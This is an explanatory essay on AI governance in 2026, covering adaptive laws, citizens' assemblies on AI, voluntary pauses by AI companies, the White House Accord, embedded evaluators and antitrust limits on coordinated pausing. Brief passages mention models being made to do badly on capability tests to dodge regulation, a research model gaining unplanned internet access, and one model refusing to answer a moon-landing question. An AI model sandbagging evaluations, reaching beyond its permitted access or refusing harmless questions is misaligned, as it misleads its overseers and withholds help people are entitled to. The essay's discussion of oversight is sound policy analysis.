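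Laws go out of date more slowly than AI time horizons grow. A duty to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons still makes sense after time horizons have doubled ten times, although the tests will need replacing.

Dario Amodei's main theme in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) was the slowness of government. He compared legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that his company had first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have been expensive and missed the real risks. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds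 up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

Amodei's company would have to obey these rules, but it may find them easier to meet than smaller competitors would. His argument about timing is strong either way. If lawmakers wait until a danger is obvious, they will be starting a years-long process just when they need its results.

### Rules that can change without a new law

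One solution is for the legislature to set the aims and let a specialist body update the details, as the EU AI Act already does. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. In the United States, Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate committee responsible for AI, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write enforceable safety standards.

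Fixed thresholds need this kind of updating. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of what it was the year before. If a model once needed 10²⁶ calculations, a company could match it three years later with less than 4% of that amount, and the new model would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

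American agencies have less freedom than the European Commission to fill gaps in a law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore have to agree on what a regulator may change and state it clearly in the law.

A law can also contain rules that tighten automatically. For example, it could require stronger security and outside approval once independent tests show that a model can do a month of AI research unaided. Deadlock normally favours opponents of regulation, but under an automatic rule the stricter requirements take effect unless somebody gathers the votes to stop them. The American pension age has risen gradually in a similar way, after a single vote by Congress in 1983.

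Automatic rules also have weaknesses. If a test result triggers expensive duties, a company has a reason to make its model do badly on the test, so the testers need to be independent and good at spotting this. The rule may also measure the wrong thing. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself fixed safety requirements, the ones that mattered least could take up 95% of its effort, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. The EU's high-risk rules were also due to start automatically, but when the date came, the standards and regulators weren't ready, and lawmakers postponed the rules.

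Strong powers that can change quickly are also easier to abuse. Amodei wants any power to block models limited to his four risks and protected against political favouritism. Congress could add published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, which would answer much of the criticism of Trump's unpublished framework. It could also guard against abuse by making the power expire after a few years unless renewed, but the power would then lapse if Congress deadlocked. A law that protects American companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, despite support in both parties.

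## Can ordinary citizens be brought into decisions about AI?

A legislature deadlocked over AI could put the question to people who don't have to win an election. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls bring together a group chosen by lot to resemble the public and give it time, evidence and a chance to argue. Opinion polls are a poor substitute. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only broad indications of what the public wants, and most people answer them without having studied the subject.

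### How the two methods work

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. In reply, 734 people filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them offered to take part for four days.
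2. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, weighting the lottery so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views.
3. On the first weekend, the members questioned experts and two national politicians. They then discussed their concerns in small groups and settled on eight sets of issues.
4. On the second weekend, they cut the eight to five and split into five groups, each of which drafted proposals on one issue.
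5. The whole assembly debated the drafts, voted where it disagreed and edited the final wording on a large screen.

The members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

A deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, ends with a private questionnaire instead of a joint decision, so participants feel less pressure to go along with the group. They first answer the questionnaire before seeing any material. They then read a briefing that people with opposing views have checked, discuss it in small groups with a neutral moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other before answering the same questionnaire again. Researchers can also compare their answers with those of a control group that didn't take part.

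Both methods give people a stronger reason to study an issue than an election does, because one person in a group of a dozen can change the discussion.

### Ireland and France

Ireland is the best-known example of citizens' assemblies leading to changes in the law. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge then spent five weekends on abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. It recommended legalisation in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban the following year.

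Neither body had the power to change anything. But the Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so there was a clear way to turn a recommendation into a binding decision. A referendum doesn't guarantee that a recommendation will be adopted. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, after the government had changed some of the wording. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, 58% of voters backed an assembly's new voting system in 2005, short of the 60% the government required.

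Proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had a less certain route into policy. President Emmanuel Macron promised in April 2019 that there would be "no filter", which implied that the proposals would go to a referendum or a parliamentary vote, or be enacted directly by executive order. Carnegie Endowment (2020) compares the convention with Britain's climate assembly, which existed only to inform politicians and had about a tenth of the budget. According to *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), the 150 French members approved 149 measures, and Macron committed to following up 146 of them.

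By two counts, the French government took up most of the convention's proposals at least in part, but few of them unchanged. *Climate law analysis*, by the French consultancy Carbone 4, found that the government had taken up 18 of the 149 proposals unchanged, 105 in part and 26 not at all. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that it had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form.

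Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. If governments treated an assembly on AI the same way, they would fund the training schemes it recommended and weaken the restrictions it proposed for companies.

### America in One Room

The best evidence on whether deliberation reduces polarisation comes from "America in One Room", a deliberative poll held over a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. The 523 American voters who completed it rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). On 26 of these, the parties began far apart, with at least 15% of each party's supporters at opposite ends of the scale.

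Some opinions changed a great deal:

| Proposal | Whose support | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Reduce the number of refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

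The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the average gap across all 26 fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, or by nearly a quarter. Their feelings towards each other changed more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, though these ratings are still cold. The control group hardly changed. People who had started with the most extreme opinions warmed to the other party the most.

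Most of this had worn off by July 2020. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that policy opinions had moved most of the way back after ten months, and that any remaining change largely disappeared when compared with the control group. The warmer feelings had faded too. But participants knew more about politics than the control group and followed the 2020 election more closely.

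Participants also voted differently from the control group. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 in the control group. Participants had been slightly more liberal from the start, which may explain part of the gap. Fishkin and colleagues predicted each participant's vote from their earlier views and background, and those near the political middle still supported Biden more than predicted. An effect this large from one weekend needs replicating. If it is real, Republican politicians may hesitate to sponsor such events, even though participants moved to the right on economic policy.

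Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading doesn't matter if a government wants advice on a particular decision, because the government can use participants' views while they are fresh. The fading matters more for an AI agreement that has to keep public support through several elections.

### Taiwan's online consultations

Assemblies reach few people, so Taiwan tried to involve more people online. In 2014, protesters occupied its parliament for three weeks over a trade deal with China. Weyl, Evans and White write in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that volunteer programmers helped calm the crisis with tools that the consultation platform vTaiwan later used.

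One of these tools, Polis, shows participants short statements written by others. Participants can agree, disagree or pass, and add their own statements, but they can't reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that win support in every group. Taiwan also trained civil servants in each ministry as "participation officers", so that someone in government was responsible for using the results.

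In 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 people and gathered about 450 of them online to discuss AI-generated scams and false information. Within months, parliament passed a law requiring online platforms to check who was paying for advertisements. This is a rare case of a public deliberation on AI quickly leading to a binding rule, but it dealt with fraud, which hardly anyone favours. An agreement to slow AI development would have far more opponents.

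### Writing rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to let the public write rules for an AI model. Their method, Collective Constitutional AI, builds on Anthropic's practice of training models to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because such participants had struggled in a pilot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

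The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and scored each by multiplying its levels of agreement in the two opinion groups. Suppose one group has two-thirds of the participants. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller would score 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while one with 70% support in both would score 0.49, even though each has 70% support overall.

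The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. This scoring lets a large minority block a statement, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it shouldn't. The model trained on it scored about the same as the other on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other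 model refused to answer.

The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and it didn't specify how to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants also vote on Polis without discussion, so their votes may reflect first impressions.

Other companies have run exercises with more discussion. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes the "community forums" that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality, and in forums in 2023 and 2024, more than 1,000 people each time discussed generative AI. In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of consulting the public.

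Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, complains that the companies did little with what they had learned. Anthropic's own staff wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. The exercises also covered how AI products should behave, not how fast companies should build more powerful ones. A company loses little by following public advice on a chatbot's behaviour, but it would lose far more by following advice to delay its next model.

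### AI as a mediator

AI can also help with the deliberation itself. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

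Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. But the members never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

Governments mostly use AI for simpler tasks such as translating and summarising comments. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers 50 cases in 22 countries, including a Finnish consultation on Polis in 2024 with more than 18,000 participants. Consulting that many people leaves less room for in-depth discussion. In the London borough of Camden, over 1,200 residents answered one question about social care, and 41 of them then discussed it in three online sessions. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, several of the 41 disliked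 audio-only discussions and wanted to see each other.

Models may also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an analysis in which *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. If such a model summarised world opinion, the summary could lean towards the model's own values, and few participants would be able to tell.

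### Deliberations on AI in 2025 and 2026

The Swiss assembly was one of several recent attempts to consult the public on AI. The table lists three others, reported in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations for AI and Online Harms Governance in Canada* (2026), the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, and The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

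| Event | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 people chosen by lot | Four days |
| Canadian youth assembly, reported in April 2026 | 100 young people in four cities, and thousands online | Seven months |
| Edinburgh assembly, spring 2026 | 99 people from government, health, finance, universities, civic groups and the public | One day |
| EU panel on democratic resilience | About 150 people chosen by lot from 27 countries | Three sessions over three months |

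AI was just one of the EU panel's subjects, and the European Commission has promised only that the 23 recommendations will inform its work.

A global citizens' assembly on AI remains a proposal. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argued for one, but the global assembly then being set up began with climate change. It had finished its international sessions on climate and food by March 2026 (Connected by Data, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central*, 2026). The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation to be part of these talks.

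### Who frames the question

Organisers choose the question, the experts and the briefing, and each choice can affect the result. Members of the French convention worked closely with the steering board and with technical and legal experts. *Deliberating on Climate Action* also reports that a strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent.

The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and helped to fund it, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. The members later proposed secure public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example, and left with a more favourable view of AI. This doesn't prove that EPFL steered them. People in the region already trusted universities more than other institutions on AI, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, although they might not have noticed skilful steering.

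The agenda can also leave out the largest dangers. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. But none of the 20 proposals would limit how powerful AI models can become.

Deliberative polls try to reduce bias by having people with opposing views check the briefing that participants read. This works less well when experts disagree about whether a danger exists, because the organisers must decide how much time each side deserves. Adding more participants won't correct a misleading briefing, since they all read the same one.

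The small size of assemblies is a less serious problem than self-selection. If 60% of the public would support a rule after studying it, there is about a 7% chance that most of a truly random group of 40 would oppose it, and less than a 1% chance with a group of 150. Self-selection is harder to fix. More than 97% of the people invited to the Swiss assembly didn't volunteer, and the lottery could correct for differences in age or education but not for unmeasured ones, such as interest in AI.

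Assemblies are also slow, so they suit some decisions better than others. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could, for example, decide what evidence would justify halting a dangerous model. Officials could then act within hours under a rule the public had a say in.

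### From a recommendation to a rule

Even excellent advice changes nothing unless someone with power adopts it. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* observes that deliberative polls end with a survey and not a vote because "no political authority is waiting for their judgment". A government could promise in advance to put an assembly's proposals to a referendum, or to a vote in parliament by a fixed date. It could still break the promise, as Macron partly did, but voters would notice that more easily than an ignored report.

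An assembly can also make it less risky for politicians to act. If informed citizens from both parties support compulsory audits of AI companies, a senator who votes for them has some protection against the charge of helping the other side. That protection depends on the wider public hearing about the result and trusting it. Assemblies also disband, whereas parties, unions and campaign groups can keep up the pressure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting groups like these and less to deliberation and choosing citizens by lottery.

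Enforcement is even harder between rival states. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, in which each side would do best to cooperate but only if it trusts the others to do the same. They think this trust requires both verification and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies invite them in and set the standards they use.

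There is some evidence that deliberation can build trust between hostile groups. After a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason (Fishkin et al., 2021). But the two communities lived under the same government and were not deciding whether to give up a military advantage.

A global assembly might show that informed people in both the United States and China want to slow AI development. But each government would still doubt that the other will keep its word, and an assembly can't inspect a secret data centre. Choosing Chinese members by lot would also require Beijing's cooperation, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether those members felt free to disagree with their government.

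## Can AI companies restrain themselves together?

AI companies can stop their own secret training runs, which a citizens' assembly can't do. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said development should slow down and promised to let outsiders check their work. If the companies slowed down together, they could lower the risk before Congress passed a law or the United States reached an agreement with China.

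### What became of earlier promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*) thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

That July, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights from theft. Others joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well their public behaviour matched these promises. The average score was about 50%, and eleven companies got no credit for protecting model weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but the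 public couldn't tell, and the government had no power to punish a company that did nothing.

Companies have also weakened promises they made on their own. In 2023 Anthropic said it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. This is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt who doubts that the others will cooperate.

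Some voluntary promises did lead to rules. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, something several companies had already done by choice. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, lists the White House commitments among the building blocks for a national law.

### What companies said, promised and did in 2026

| Date | What they said | What they promised | What they had done by early December |
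|---|---|---|---|
| July: employees' statement | The world lacks the tools to slow AI down deliberately | Nothing on behalf of any company | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were holding safety talks by September |
| July to October: OpenAI's pauses | Companies may have to pace development | No lasting limit on speed | OpenAI stopped some of its training three times |
| 12 September: Amodei's first essay | Four company leaders supported pacing | Anthropic and OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators | Six METR researchers had worked inside Anthropic since mid-October |
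| 29 September: White House Accord | Each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology | Four layers of controls and audits | The companies had set deadlines, the first of them on 31 December |
| 30 November: Amodei's second essay | The industry should slow down but not stop | Anthropic would try out a 14-day wait before using new models to improve their successors | Anthropic had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks |

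The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government for help. Those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

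OpenAI was already pausing some of its work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November it had cut its frontier training runs off from the live internet.

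These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice. But the July and September pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own security, and the company resumed once it had dealt with them. Stopping because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared would be harder to justify to staff and investors, particularly if competitors kept going.

### Four leaders agree, up to a point

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would set common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators.

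Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, though *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that the leaders endorsed "variations" of the proposal.

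The variations were large. Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* quotes Altman explaining two days later that pacing did not mean stopping. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Holding back a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it does little about Amodei's main worry, recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

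President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying it would endanger the American lead over China. Two weeks later, he and the companies agreed on an alternative.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

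1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
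4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its auditor and will have a large say in how it is tested. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it created no new regulatory requirements. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

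Supporters of the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the boards is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White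 House as saying only that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January.

The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't started work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is also no penalty for missing a deadline. The dates still make these promises easier to check than those of 2023, and a company that has hired no auditor by January will struggle to hide it.

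### What Anthropic did next

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- A government agency or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block an unacceptably dangerous model.
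- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation.
- The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company will wait longer if its security and alignment aren't good enough by then, although smaller research projects continue. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and that no security incident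 had prompted the delay.

A six-week delay isn't trivial, since the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by about 30% in that time at the rate METR measured in November. But Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the month it announced the delay. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. If a company produced a new generation every 120 days and could make no progress on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models. Amodei also wants the wait to give people time to study a new model before the company uses it to help build its successor, and even two weeks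 would help with that.

### Embedded evaluators

Any agreement to slow down needs someone to check that companies are keeping it. Embedded evaluators can do this by comparing what a company does with what it says it does. Tests of finished models can't, because they don't reveal what happened during training or how a company is using a model internally. At Anthropic, embedded evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that METR's researchers have had this access since mid-October.

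The accord's auditors could have far less access, since a company may just ask an outsider for an occasional assessment. Even Anthropic limits access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither shows them everything an employee would see, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October study are one example.

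Independence is a bigger concern, since the evaluators' access depends on company policy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the law, by contrast, requires banks to give their supervisors desks, and that banks face heavy fines for breaking the rules. Karpf also sees a problem with pay, since Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, many will eventually apply for a job at the company they are evaluating. If the company or its investors pay them the full amount, the evaluators depend on the company's money. Karpf compares this to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

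A law could reduce these problems by guaranteeing evaluators access, paying them from a levy on all frontier companies, and making them wait before taking a job at one. Without such a law, evaluators could still embarrass a company by resigning publicly or publishing a critical report, but they are more likely to expose a broken promise than to prevent one.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar influence.

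This can work without any agreement between companies, as long as the practice costs little compared with the value of what it attracts. Suppose admitting evaluators costs a company $20 million a year but helps it hire people who are worth an extra $100 million to it. Its rivals then have a good reason to admit evaluators too. But if a six-week delay costs the company $2 billion in lost sales, the same hiring advantage covers only a twentieth of that. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day. No rival is known to have matched the delay in pretraining, although that delay had only just become public in early December.

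Mowshowitz also suggests that candidates may name a safety practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about. He adds that Anthropic's strategy involves racing to build superintelligence as well as racing to be safe. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. The race to the top may therefore spread good habits without reducing companies' reasons to hurry.

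### Coordinated pausing

A more direct approach is to agree in advance on what would make everyone stop. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out such a scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. It has five steps:

1. Companies or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
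2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

During a pause, companies would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it, so Alaga and Schuett think members of the scheme should not release frontier models openly.

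Tying the pause to a failed test answers one objection to the 2023 letter, that it asked everyone to stop for six months whatever their models could do. The test also gives companies a goal to work towards during the pause. But they would have to decide how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. A company could design its tests so that its models pass. If different auditors tested different companies, a company that was behind might want a pause to catch up.

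OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in resembled the second step, though it was triggered by an incident rather than a planned test. No rule required other companies to stop or specified what OpenAI had to fix before anyone could resume.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

A shared pause could break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", or regardless of any justification. Felstead explains that a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks like a limit on output.

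If AI companies are sued under antitrust law for agreeing to restrain themselves, safety may not be a valid defense. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court might view AI differently, since a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. But customers and state governments can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement, and a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused.

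Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses how risky each would be under antitrust law.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Companies can ignore the pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract with each other | The companies, through penalties | A company can pay the penalty and carry on | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
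| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power | Lower than for a direct contract, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A law requires companies to pause | A regulator | A legislature has to pass it | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause works better when companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who breaks it, but these steps are also evidence of an agreement.

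Other forms of cooperation are legally safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety tests, incident reports, shared research methods and common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. None of this requires a company to produce less, although companies could still get into legal trouble if they exchanged commercial secrets such as prices or release plans.

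### Do companies need a waiver?

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety measures. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) gives Lehane's reasons: airlines may already share sensitive information for safety, and the Obama administration made clear that companies could exchange information about cyberattacks.

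Amodei and Altman can both be right, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Lehane's examples are good precedents for sharing test results and warnings, but they don't show that competitors may agree to develop new products more slowly.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

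The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement to slow down. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. The clearest promise that Altman matched was to admit evaluators, which limits nobody's output. Whatever happens in court, the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep future statements about pacing vague, which is unhelpful because rivals need to know exactly what a company will do.

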